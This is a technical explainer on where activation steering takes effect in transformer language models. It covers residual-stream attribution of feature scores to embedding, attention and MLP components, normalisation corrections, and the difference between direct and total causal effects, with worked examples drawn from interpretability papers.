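# Where activation steering takes effect: the layer where a feature was found, or earlier layers that supplied its signal

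## The two questions and the parts of a transformer they concern

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. An experimenter takes a vector that represents a concept, such as refusal or positive sentiment, and adds it to the model's activations, the numbers passed from one layer to the next. The text the model then produces tends to show more of that concept. Researchers usually obtain the vector by comparing the activations at one chosen layer on texts that have the concept with those on texts that lack it.

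This procedure does not show whether the chosen layer computed the concept's signal or an earlier layer computed it and the signal persisted. It also does not show how later parts of the model respond to the added vector, which has no visible effect until they do. "Where steering takes effect" can therefore mean the components that produced the signal or the components that respond to the added vector, and the two meanings require different experiments.

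### The residual stream and the blocks that write to it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called the embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL). Each token position has one running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The paper studies models with at most two layers, but this additive structure is part of the architecture and holds at any size.

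A layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Each takes the stream as input and adds its result back to it. The attention block has several heads that work in parallel and bring in information from other token positions. Elhage and colleagues split each head into a QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and an OV circuit, which determines what it copies from there. The MLP block works on one position at a time. A signal at the last token of a prompt must therefore come from that token or arrive through an attention head.

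Write $x_L$ for the stream entering layer $L$ at one position. The layer updates it in two steps:

$$m_L = x_L + \mathrm{Attn}_L(\mathrm{Norm}(x_L)), \qquad x_{L+1} = m_L + \mathrm{MLP}_L(\mathrm{Norm}(m_L))$$

The attention block also receives the normalised streams of the preceding positions, which the formula omits for brevity. Both blocks only add to the stream, so whatever layer 5 adds is still part of the sum at layer 20 unless a block in between adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. Certain MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, which would erase what they read.

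"Norm" stands for normalisation. The usual variant, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant, so a block's input depends on the stream's direction but not its length. The stream grows longer with depth, so adding a steering vector of fixed size may change its direction much less at a late layer than at an early one. Vu and Nguyen (2025) measured this growth in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Angular Steering*. Some models, such as Gemma 2, also normalise after each block, so their formula needs a further step.

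The phrase "layer $L$" is a common source of error because papers use it for different points in the stream. Vu and Nguyen use the index for the stream before the layer's blocks have acted, as the formula above does. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, use it for the stream afterwards. The interpretability library TransformerLens has a separate name for each point, listed in its *TransformerBridge Model Structure* as resid_pre (before attention), resid_mid (between attention and MLP) and resid_post (after the MLP). Layer 12's blocks may have written all of a refusal direction reported "at layer 12" if it came from resid_post, but they cannot have contributed to it if it came from resid_pre.

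### Feature directions and how researchers find them

A feature direction $d$ is a vector in the residual stream whose dot product with the activation $x_L$ tracks a concept. This dot product, $s_L = d \cdot x_L$, is the feature score. It is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. For a two-sided concept like sentiment, it is positive at one end and negative at the other.

The simplest way to get a direction is to take the mean activation over examples with the concept and subtract the mean over examples without it, which gives the difference-of-means vector. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this for deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took 306 true facts, removed the last five words of each, and placed the remaining fragment after a system prompt describing either an honest or a deceptive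 assistant. They read activations only on the fragment, so the two classes contained identical words and subtraction cancelled what the pairs shared.

A linear probe is a linear classifier, often logistic regression, trained to separate the two classes. Its weight vector serves as the direction, which can be close to the one given by difference of means. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) used five methods to derive a sentiment direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The difference-of-means and logistic-regression directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99, and the lowest similarity across all five methods was 0.73.

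A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions without labelled examples and expresses each activation as a sum of a few of them. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* is an open collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. Its release for the 4-billion-parameter chat model, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, includes separate SAEs at every layer for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. The choice of site matters when tracing a feature's origin, because an SAE on an MLP output decomposes only what that block contributed, while an SAE on the residual stream decomposes the accumulated total.

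A direction found in the stream by any of these methods shows that the signal was present at a given depth, but little about how it got there. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested ten layers in a LLaMA, a Qwen and a Gemma model and found that probing performance varied little from three eighths of the depth upward. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For all three concepts, the layer chosen for the main experiments scored within 0.006 of the best layer. Such a plateau would be expected if early layers wrote the signal and nothing removed it, but it could also appear if every layer recomputed the signal. The plateau therefore mainly shows that the choice of finding layer (the layer at which the researchers extract the direction) can be close to arbitrary.

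### The upstream and the downstream question

The upstream question is which components supplied the feature's signal at the finding layer. The candidates are the embedding and the attention and MLP blocks up to that point. The residual stream is the sum of their outputs, so the feature score splits into one contribution from each. The inherited share is the part from the embedding and earlier layers.

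The downstream question is which components after the injection layer, where the experimenter adds the steering vector, turn that vector into changed behaviour. Within one pass through the model, components below the injection layer cannot take part, because they have already finished computing when the vector is added. If someone finds a direction at the output of layer 12 and injects it there, the upstream components are at or below layer 12 and the downstream components are above it. Earlier layers may well have supplied the signal from which the researchers derived the vector, but they do not carry the effect of the injection.

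The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* also distinguishes upstream attributions to a feature from that feature's downstream effects, in this case for transcoders, which are dictionaries that approximate an MLP block's output from its input. It notes that both are easier to analyse when the experimenter freezes the attention patterns, because the direct connections between transcoder features are then linear.

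The finding layer and the injection layer are separate choices, and so is the text from which the vector comes. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, searched over both layers independently in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that requested a behaviour, before any answer was written, steered successfully 48% of the time on average, compared with about 20% for vectors from answers that displayed the behaviour. This counts against the assumption that a state that reveals a concept is also a good source of a vector for producing it. The evidence on layers also counts against it, but less consistently. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best steering layer can be well before the best detection layer, whereas in *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) the layers that separated the classes best usually steered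 nearly as well as any.

### Adding, ablating and scaling

The steering operation determines what we can learn from an experiment about where a feature's signal came from. Let $h$ be the activation at the point of intervention, $d$ a unit feature direction, and $s = d \cdot h$ the feature score before the intervention.

| Operation | New activation | New feature score | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
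| Additive steering | $h + \alpha d$ | $s + \alpha$ | $\alpha$ |
| Directional ablation | $h - (d \cdot h)\,d$ | $0$ | $-s$ |
| Scaling by $1 + c$ | $(1 + c)\,h$ | $(1 + c)\,s$ | $c\,s$ |

The change is independent of $s$ only in the first row. Additive steering supplies its own signal, so it can work on a prompt where no earlier layer wrote the feature. Tigges and colleagues started a glowing film review and added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction to the first-layer stream. The continuations became increasingly negative and stayed largely coherent, although nothing in the prompt had supplied that negativity. This is evidence that later components respond to the direction, but it doesn't answer the upstream question. How strongly they respond may still depend on what else is in the stream.

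Directional ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along $d$, which comes from the embedding and earlier blocks. If that part is zero, ablation does nothing. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction while a Pythia model classified film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. It lost 36% when they ablated the direction only at commas. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so attention heads must have brought the signal there from other words.

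However, an ablation result does not by itself show where a feature originates, because experimenters often ablate in many places at once. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes the standard implementation, which removes the direction at every token position in every layer. This removes both the signal inherited from earlier layers and any new signal that later blocks would have written. Ablation at a single layer removes only what has accumulated by that layer, and a later block can write the feature again.

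*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) uses addition to test whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablation to test whether it is necessary. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one direction passed both tests for refusals of harmful requests. For refusals in general contexts, such as declining a harmless physics question because an instruction says to refuse everything, even five directions together did not give reliable control. Success with addition alone would therefore be weak evidence that the model's own refusals depend on the added direction.

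Scaling multiplies an existing activation. Stoehr and colleagues learned a single number for each of many locations in a model, which could strengthen, weaken or reverse the activation there but could not otherwise change its direction. On two synthetic tasks in GPT-2 small, this flipped the model's preferred answer about as effectively as additive vectors did. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, with one site per layer, scaling uses 912 parameters, while additive vectors use roughly 1.46 million. Since scaling can only act on what an activation already contains, a successful intervention on one block's output is some evidence that the block carried relevant signal. Stoehr and colleagues caution, however, that interventions elsewhere might work equally well.

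Normalisation adds a complication when the experimenter scales the whole stream instead of one block's output. Doubling the stream leaves the next block's normalised input unchanged, so the block produces the same output, which is now smaller relative to the stream.

### What an upstream analysis can find

The layer where a feature was found may have computed it. In that case, the feature's score is low in the residual stream entering the layer and jumps when the layer's attention or MLP block adds its output. Alternatively, an earlier component, possibly the embedding, may have written the signal into the stream, which carried it forward, and the later layer added little. For example, the word "terrible" can have a negative sentiment score before any block has acted on it.

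Later blocks may also have rebuilt the signal at several layers by renewing, correcting or reversing what they received. For example, Tigges and colleagues tracked the sentiment score of words such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" through the layers of GPT-2 small, and saw it start negative and turn positive some layers later. Across 27 such examples of negation, the score changed sign between layers 1 and 10 in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on how they derived the sentiment direction. A sentiment direction at layer 10 would thus pick up a signal that differs from the embedding's in both sign and size. They suspected that MLP blocks do much of the reversing but did not establish it.

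Whether a signal counts as computed in a layer or carried forward from earlier ones can also depend on the token position. In a film-review prompt for the same model, two attention heads in layer 7 copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the neutral word "movie". The signal is new at "movie" in layer 7, but it was already present at the adjective in earlier layers.

The origin of a feature's signal affects how easily a probe fails as a monitor. A score that comes mostly from the embeddings of a few telltale words can drop when a user rephrases the request, even if the model behaves just as before. The origin also determines which layers' weights to edit. Changing the blocks of the finding layer will achieve little if earlier layers wrote the feature, and changing one earlier layer may achieve little if later ones rebuild it.

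## Splitting a feature's score into embedding, attention and MLP contributions

Because the residual stream is a sum, a feature's score at the layer where it was found splits into one number for the embedding, one for each attention block and one for each MLP block. Each number is that component's direct contribution to the score. Computing these contributions is called dot-product attribution, and it requires only stored activations from ordinary runs of the model, without training or gradients.

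### The procedure and its derivation

1. Fix the direction $d$ (at unit length), a set of concept prompts, a set of neutral prompts, and the token position at which to read the score.
2. Run the model on every prompt. At that position, store the vector that enters the first layer and the vector that each attention and MLP block adds to the stream.
3. Take the dot product of each stored vector with $d$ and average each component's results within each set of prompts.
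4. Add up the averages and compare the total with the average of $d \cdot x_L$, computed directly from the stream.

The derivation starts from the way a layer updates the stream. Let $a_l$ be the vector that layer $l$'s attention block adds at the chosen position, $f_l$ the vector that its MLP block adds, and $e$ the stream entering layer 1. In most recent models $e$ is simply the token's embedding, while GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position. Each layer then gives $x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l + f_l$, and repeating this from layer 1 up to the layer before $L$ gives

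$$x_L = e + \sum_{l=1}^{L-1} a_l + \sum_{l=1}^{L-1} f_l$$

$$d \cdot x_L = d \cdot e + \sum_{l=1}^{L-1} d \cdot a_l + \sum_{l=1}^{L-1} d \cdot f_l$$

For a direction found in the stream after layer 24, the split has 49 terms, one for the embedding and two for each layer. For a direction found between a layer's attention and MLP blocks, the split has one term for the embedding, two for each earlier layer, and one for that layer's attention block.

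Averages and differences of streams split in the same way, so the method also works on a difference-of-means vector. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b, using pairs of stories written by a language model. The stories in each pair shared a setup, but one showed a concept and the other its opposite. The paper split each resulting vector into an embedding difference plus one attention difference and one MLP difference per layer. The parts added up to the vector within 1% in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A much larger gap would suggest a bookkeeping error, such as taking $d$ from the stream after a layer but leaving that layer out of the sum.

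The direction must stay the same for every component, including those far below the layer where the feature was found. Scherbakov and colleagues measured the contributions of Qwen3-8B's MLP blocks along two directions, the feature vector as it entered each block and the feature vector at the end of the model. The median contribution turned from negative to positive at block 22 (counting from 0) with the first direction and at block 19 with the second, so the choice of direction changes its sign in blocks 19 to 21.

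It is also better to split the score on prompts that were not used to compute the direction. A difference-of-means vector includes chance differences between its source prompts, and on those same prompts each component's chance differences tend to count as positive contributions. This matters most with few examples. When Scherbakov and colleagues derived two vectors for the same concept from separate sets of eight stories per side, the cosine similarity was only 0.39 to 0.47, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories per side. Their split used eight stories per side, so their medians over 259 concept pairs are more reliable than a split for any single pair would be.

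### Why the sum is exact although the blocks are nonlinear

Each block is a nonlinear function of the stream it receives. For example, the output of layer 3's MLP depends on everything the first two layers added to the stream, and doubling one of their contributions would not double that output. The nonlinearity affects what each block outputs, but the model combines those outputs by addition. The sum is therefore exact for a given prompt, because it uses the vectors the blocks produced on that prompt.

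In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt agrees that the stream is a sum of block outputs, each with weight 1 (his formula omits the embedding, which the check in step 4 needs). But he warns that adding a vector $v$ to the stream at one layer does more than add $v$ to the stream at later layers, because it also changes the input, and therefore the output, of every block in between.

He also points out that a network without residual connections is "linear" in the same sense, because its last activation is a weighted sum of all layer outputs, with a weight of 1 on the last layer and 0 on the others. Dot-product attribution would assign that network's whole score to the last layer, whatever the earlier layers had computed. The split shows exactly what each component added in one run, but it does not by itself show what caused the score.

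### A worked example

The table lists each component's average contribution to the feature score in an invented three-layer model. The feature's direction was found in the stream after layer 3.

| Component | Concept prompts | Neutral prompts | Difference | Share of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.5% |
| Attention 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5% |
| MLP 1 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 45% |
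| Attention 2 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 40% |
| MLP 2 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −10% |
| Attention 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5% |
| MLP 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 15% |
| Total | 7.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 100% |

On the concept prompts, the two blocks of layer 3 supply 2.1 of the 7.0, or 30%, but they also supply 1.3 on the neutral prompts, where the concept is absent. Layer 3 therefore supplies only 0.8 of the 4.0 difference between the two sets, or 20%. The other 80% is the inherited share, nearly all of it from MLP 1 and attention 2. Most of the signal that distinguishes the concept is thus computed before layer 3, even though the direction was found there.

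The inherited share can be calculated without the full table. It is the difference in score entering the finding layer divided by the difference leaving it, using the same $d$ for both. In the example, the scores entering layer 3 are 4.9 and 1.7, a difference of 3.2. The difference leaving the layer is 4.0, so the inherited share is 80%. Repeating the measurement at every layer shows how much each layer adds in total, but not how much of that comes from attention and how much from the MLP.

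Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, use such a profile to choose the layer to analyse, picking the one where the probe's mean score on positive examples rises most in a single step. In Gemma-2-2B, this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. With a fixed direction, each step is exactly that layer's own contribution. But because the rule uses only positive examples, it also counts whatever a layer adds to every prompt. Subtracting the mean score on negative examples would remove this shared part.

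### Why the contrast is the figure to report

The zero point of a raw feature score is arbitrary. If MLP 3 added a further 10 along $d$ on every prompt, the totals would become 17.0 and 13.0, and layer 3's share of the raw score would rise from 30% to 71%. The model would still separate the two sets of prompts exactly as before, and a probe would only need a higher threshold. Layer 3's share of the difference between the totals would still be 20%.

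In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) split the difference between two prompts in the same way. They run prompts that differ in one fact, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and subtract each component's output on one from its output on the other. They then project these differences onto a direction that separates the two answers, which they get by running "Paris" and "Rome" through the model on their own. The components' scores add up to the whole difference between the prompts along that direction.

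A contrast removes only what the two sets of prompts share, so the choice of neutral prompts partly determines what the split measures. Stories about honesty and deception share a subject that a cooking recipe lacks. Scherbakov and colleagues computed a separate direction for this shared situation in Qwen3-8B. It was nearly perpendicular to the direction separating honesty from deception and about as long. The MLP blocks changed both directions by similar proportions. Block 10 removed about a tenth of each, and block 22 added about 4% to each. Comparing stories about honesty with recipes would mix the two signals, and the profile of MLP contributions would not show this. The attention contributions differed somewhat more, adding 18% to the honesty-deception direction at block 19 and 11% to the shared situation.

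Percentages become hard to interpret when large contributions cancel. In all three models, a run of MLP blocks in the first half or middle of the network contributed negatively along the final direction: blocks 9 to 18 in Qwen3-8B, 5 to 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and 15 to 22 in gemma-2-9b. At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, the accumulated attention and MLP outputs pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of around −0.7. A modest score in the middle of a model can therefore be what remains after two large contributions mostly cancel, and attention's share of it may well exceed 100%. Percentages should be reported with the signed contributions, and averaging over prompts before dividing helps because a single prompt with a total near zero produces very large shares.

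### Splitting attention by head and source token

In the invented example, attention 2 supplies 40% of the difference. An attention block can only bring in information from the positions it attends to, so the next step is to find out which head brought the signal and from where. The output of an attention block is a sum over its heads, and each head's output is a weighted sum over source positions. At position $t$,

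$$d \cdot a_l = \sum_h \sum_{j \le t} A_h(t,j)\; d \cdot \big(W_{O,h} V_h(j)\big)$$

where $A_h(t,j)$ is the share of head $h$'s attention that goes from position $t$ to position $j$, $V_h(j)$ is the value vector that the head computes there, and $W_{O,h}$ is the matrix that maps it into the residual stream. Each term is the contribution of one head from one source token.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) used this split for direct logit attribution, where the score is a logit (the model's score for a possible next token) instead of a feature's score. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) applied it to SAE features and named it direct feature attribution. Here the feature's encoder weights replace $d$, and the split applies to the activation before the SAE sets negative values to zero. In one example, the paper ran GPT-2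 small on the text "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She". For a feature in layer 3's attention output at "She", the split pointed back to the token "anda", the second part of the first name.

The formula takes the attention weights as given, so it can show that a head brought the signal from "anda" but not why the head attended to that token, which depends on the QK circuit. The signal also may not come from the word "anda" itself, because by layer 3 the residual stream at that position may already contain information from the words before it. For example, Tigges and colleagues ablated sentiment at commas, where earlier heads had put it.

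Often no single source token supplies most of the signal. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained probes to recognise the relation between two named entities, such as parent and child, from the output of individual attention heads just before the model wrote the second name. With five possible relations and five training examples of each, accuracy was about 90% in four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When they kept only what the heads had taken from the last token of the first name, accuracy fell to about 65%. Much of what the probes used must therefore have come from elsewhere in the text.

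Popovič and Färber also split each probe decision by head and source token. A probe with more than two classes has no single feature direction, so they subtract a weighted average of the other classes' probe weights from the predicted class's weights. They caution that the scores explain the probe's decision and not the model's own computation.

Researchers can take these dot products in either the residual stream or a head's own smaller space and get the same result, since $d \cdot (W_O z) = (W_O^\top d) \cdot z$ for any head output $z$. Saurez and colleagues prefer the head's space, arguing that projecting outputs into the stream adds noise, but the choice affects the result only if a later step divides by a vector's length.

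### Biases and normalisation

The blocks of GPT-2 add constant vectors, called biases, to their outputs. A bias contributes the same amount on every prompt, so it counts toward the raw total but cancels out in the difference between prompts. The biases in a head's value vectors also add up to a constant for the whole head, because the attention weights sum to 1. But when the head's contribution is split by source token, a token that receives half of the attention also receives half of the bias term, whatever that token is. This mainly inflates the contribution of the first token of a text, which many heads attend to heavily. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that 55% of heads in one GPT-2 model gave the first token at least 30% of their attention. Listing the bias term separately avoids the problem.

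For Gemma 2, with its extra normalisation after each block, the vector to store is the normalised one, since that is what enters the stream. The split by block then remains exact. A split by head needs a further rule because the normalisation acts on the heads' combined output. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) derives one for LayerNorm, an older relative of RMSNorm that also subtracts the mean of a vector's entries. If $y$ is a sum of parts $y_j$, then

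$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - \mathrm{mean}(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $s(y)$ is the standard deviation of the whole vector's entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. For RMSNorm, the mean and $\beta$ disappear and the root mean square replaces $s(y)$. The rule is exact, but every head's part is divided by a number that depends on all the heads together.

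So far, the score has been a dot product with the stream itself. Some probes and SAEs take the normalised stream as input, and logits always depend on it. Scherbakov and colleagues detect features by cosine similarity, which also involves dividing by the length of the stream. For RMSNorm, the score becomes

$$d \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(x_L) = \frac{(d \odot \gamma) \cdot x_L}{r(x_L)}$$

where $r(x_L)$ is the root mean square of the stream's entries. The usual solution is to measure $r$ on each prompt, freeze it, and divide every contribution by it. The contributions then add up exactly to the new score.

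Freezing the scale can nevertheless distort the contrast, because $r$ varies between prompts. Suppose that the numbers in the table already include $\gamma$, and that $r$ is 2.0 on the concept prompts and 1.5 on the neutral ones. The scores become 3.5 and 2.0. The embedding now contributes 0.5 and 0.6, so it seems to count against the concept although it wrote slightly more on the concept prompts. Layer 3's share of the difference drops from 20% to 12%. A remedy is to list the change of scale separately. With $S_+$ and $S_-$ for the two totals before normalisation and $r_+$ and $r_-$ for the two scales,

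$$\frac{S_+}{r_+} - \frac{S_-}{r_-} = \frac{S_+ - S_-}{2}\left(\frac{1}{r_+} + \frac{1}{r_-}\right) + \frac{S_+ + S_-}{2}\left(\frac{1}{r_+} - \frac{1}{r_-}\right)$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 2.33 − 0.83. The first term comes from what the components wrote and splits 80 to 20 as before, while the second comes only from the change in scale.

Freezing the scale also leaves out each component's own effect on $r$. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* measured the resulting error for next-token logits in GPT-2 small. For each attention head, it compared the frozen-scale contribution with the direct effect, found by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalising again. The two differed by 49% of the average size of the effect. In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, they were identical. Nearly all attribution to logits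 relies on an approximation of this kind, and the direct-path score in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) goes further and omits the final normalisation.

*READ* (2026), a paper on attribution in video models, describes the error geometrically. A fixed direction gives credit to a component that only makes the stream vector longer or shorter, although this doesn't change a score taken after normalisation. In the video models, 32% to 44% of the classifier's direction lay along the stream vector, where a change has no effect on the score. *READ* replaces the fixed direction with a gradient averaged over the change that each block makes. A score taken directly from the stream avoids this error, which is a good reason to find and read directions there.

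### How source text and token position change the vector

The split takes $d$ as given, but $d$ depends on the text and the tokens from which researchers derive it. Ye and colleagues found that the better choice of tokens depends on the text. When they derived $d$ from the prompt alone, the average success rate was 48% using the last token and 33% using the mean over all tokens. When they derived it from the prompt and an answer, the rate was 25% using the last token and 43% using the mean.

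Ye and colleagues attribute this to whether the model is about to produce the behaviour or has already produced it. They tested the idea on 16 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, where the task is complete once the answer appears. Vectors from the last token before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over text that included the answer. A vector averaged over a long answer in a particular style mixes the two states, because at many points the model is still about to continue in that style. When they removed the component of these vectors along a direction taken from before the answer, success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points.

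These success rates are the best found in a search over layers and strengths, which inflates all of them. But the ranking seems sound, because when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on one set of questions and tested on another, vectors from the last prompt token still beat vectors averaged over answers by 20 to 29 points.

The wording around the source tokens appears to matter less than which tokens are read. Scherbakov and colleagues placed the same stories in five prompt formats and averaged only over story tokens. At layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, the resulting vectors had mean cosine similarities of roughly 0.92 to 0.97 between formats. This test is fairly easy to pass, because any added description was the same for both stories in a pair and could largely cancel out. Similar vectors also may not steer equally well. The language of the stories had a clearer effect. In the middle layers, the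 Mandarin stories shifted the vector by 9% to 12% of its length relative to the other four languages, and the difference was already detectable in the embeddings.

Token position also determines which components can contribute. If all prompts end in the same token, as they do when a chat template closes each one, the embedding contributes zero to the difference, and the signal has to arrive through an attention head. The same is true of Bajwa and Poesio's identical sentence fragments. When a vector is averaged over answers, the words differ, so the embedding and the earliest blocks can supply part of the signal directly. Some apparent early computation may only be word identity. Scherbakov and colleagues left the first three MLP blocks out of one comparison because copied information about the input token dominated those blocks' large contributions.

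In their measurements on 3.3 million story tokens in Qwen3-8B, a token's feature score near the first block correlated at 0.36 with whether the word itself suited the concept or its opposite. By the output, this correlation had fallen to 0.075. The correlation with the preceding words was 0.44 at block 22. From block 7 onwards, punctuation gave the cleanest signal, followed by function words such as "the" and then content words. In the embeddings, this order was reversed. Splitting the score at a content word and at the following comma can therefore give quite different inherited shares for the same concept in the same text.

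Even at a well-chosen position, much of the activation has nothing to do with the concept. Ye and colleagues compared the state at the end of a full prompt with the state after only its final question and opening words, without the instruction or examples that requested the behaviour. The two states had a cosine similarity of 0.82 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.77 in Gemma-2-9B-IT and 0.55 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Subtracting this matched ending instead of ordinary negative examples raised the success rate of mean-based vectors from 58% to 73% in Qwen, from 60% to 86% in Gemma and from 35% to 55% in Llama. Neutral prompts with the same ending would also be a sensible choice for splitting the score, because most of the ending's contribution would then cancel.

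## Whether the dot product identifies the cause

Dot-product attribution measures what each component wrote along the feature direction in one run. Testing whether a component caused the score requires another run, in which an experimenter changes that component's output. The direct effect is the change in the score when every other output stays the same. The total effect is the change when all later components recompute their outputs from the altered stream. The direct contribution measured by the dot product always equals the direct effect, but it can be larger or smaller than the total effect and can even have the opposite sign.

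### Direct and total effects

Suppose that component $c$ adds the vector $o_c$ to the stream at the chosen position, and that an experimenter replaces it with $o_c'$ while freezing all other outputs. The stream at the finding layer then changes by exactly $o_c' - o_c$, so the score falls by

$$\mathrm{DE}_c = d \cdot (o_c - o_c')$$

If the component's output is replaced with the zero vector, the fall in the score is the component's direct contribution to the raw score. If it is replaced with the component's average output on the neutral prompts, the average fall over the concept prompts is the component's contribution to the difference in average score between the concept and neutral prompts.

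Now let the later components respond, and write $\tilde{o}_j$ for the output of component $j$ after the change. The score falls by

$$\mathrm{TE}_c = d \cdot (o_c - o_c') + \sum_{j \text{ after } c} d \cdot (o_j - \tilde{o}_j)$$

Activations stored from ordinary runs are enough to compute the first term but not the second, because they do not include the outputs that the later components would have produced. The second term can have either sign and can be larger than the first.

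In the invented three-layer model, MLP 1 contributed 1.8 to the score difference of 4.0. Suppose an experimenter removes MLP 1's contrast by replacing its outputs on the concept prompts with its neutral outputs at every token position, then runs the rest of the model. Attention 2's contribution falls from 1.6 to 0.4, MLP 2's moves from −0.4 to −0.1, and the others stay the same. The score difference drops from 4.0 to 1.3, so MLP 1's total effect is 2.7. Its own output accounts for 1.8 of this and attention 2 for another 1.2, while MLP 2 offsets 0.3 by subtracting less than before. Three quarters of attention 2's apparent contribution was therefore signal relayed from MLP 1.

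Total effects cannot replace direct contributions in the table because they do not sum to the whole difference. If removing attention 2's contrast changed no later output, its total effect would be 1.6. Adding MLP 1's 2.7 gives 4.3, which is too high because both figures include the relayed 1.2. Direct contributions show which component wrote the signal in its final form, while total effects measure how much of the signal would disappear without a given component.

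The dot product differs most from the causal effect when the signal comes from another token. A component's direct contribution includes only what it writes at the position where the experimenter takes the score. A signal that a block writes at an earlier token adds exactly zero to that block's direct contribution, even if an attention head later copies the signal to the scored position. In the film-review prompt that Tigges and colleagues studied, splitting the score at "movie" would give credit to the two heads in layer 7 that copied the sentiment, but none to the components that had marked the adjective as positive.

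The inherited share has the same limitation. It was 80% in the example, and layer 3's contribution of 0.8 did not change when MLP 1 lost its contrast. If MLP 3 had also been relaying an earlier signal, more than 80% of the score would have depended on earlier layers.

### Erasure by later components

Later components can also remove what an earlier one wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, documented this in GELU-4L, a small four-layer model. They followed the output of one head in the first layer with a projection ratio,

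$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

which gives the proportion of a vector $b$ that is present in a vector $a$. With $b$ as the head's output and $a$ as the stream, the ratio was close to 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of that block's eight heads wrote vectors pointing against the early head's output, and together they removed a median of 91% of it.

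To check that the six heads were reacting to the early head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the input that determines what those heads copy. The projection ratio after the block then stayed at 0.91, so the erasure depended mostly on the early head's output being present.

This made direct logit attribution misleading. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", attribution credited the early head with favouring "bottom" over "top". But the credit stayed the same when the experimenters replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head could not have been using anything in the prompt. The same replacement strongly changed the results for four other heads with high attribution scores. Across random samples of training text, the six later heads on average cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution.

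The example concerns one head in one small model, and a comparison with neutral prompts would have exposed it, because the head's contribution was nearly the same on every text and would mostly have cancelled out in the difference. The comparison does not help when the erased signal varies with the concept. The split then shows a positive contribution from the component that writes the signal and a negative one from the component that erases it. Their sum is correct, but a ranking by size would put the first component near the top even though little of its output survives. If the erasure happens after the finding layer, the split does not show it, and the component gets a high score for a signal that most later layers never receive.

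### Compensation by later components

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport a person played, and measured effects on the logit of the model's most likely next token. They calculated each attention and MLP block's direct effect from its output, with the final normalisation frozen, and measured its total effect by replacing that output with the block's output on other prompts.

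In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect was the smaller of the two measures, although it would be expected to be larger because removing a block can also disrupt the blocks that rely on it. The two measures were poorly correlated outside the late layers. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more than usual, and several late MLP blocks that normally lowered the logit lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues named the attention layer's response the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

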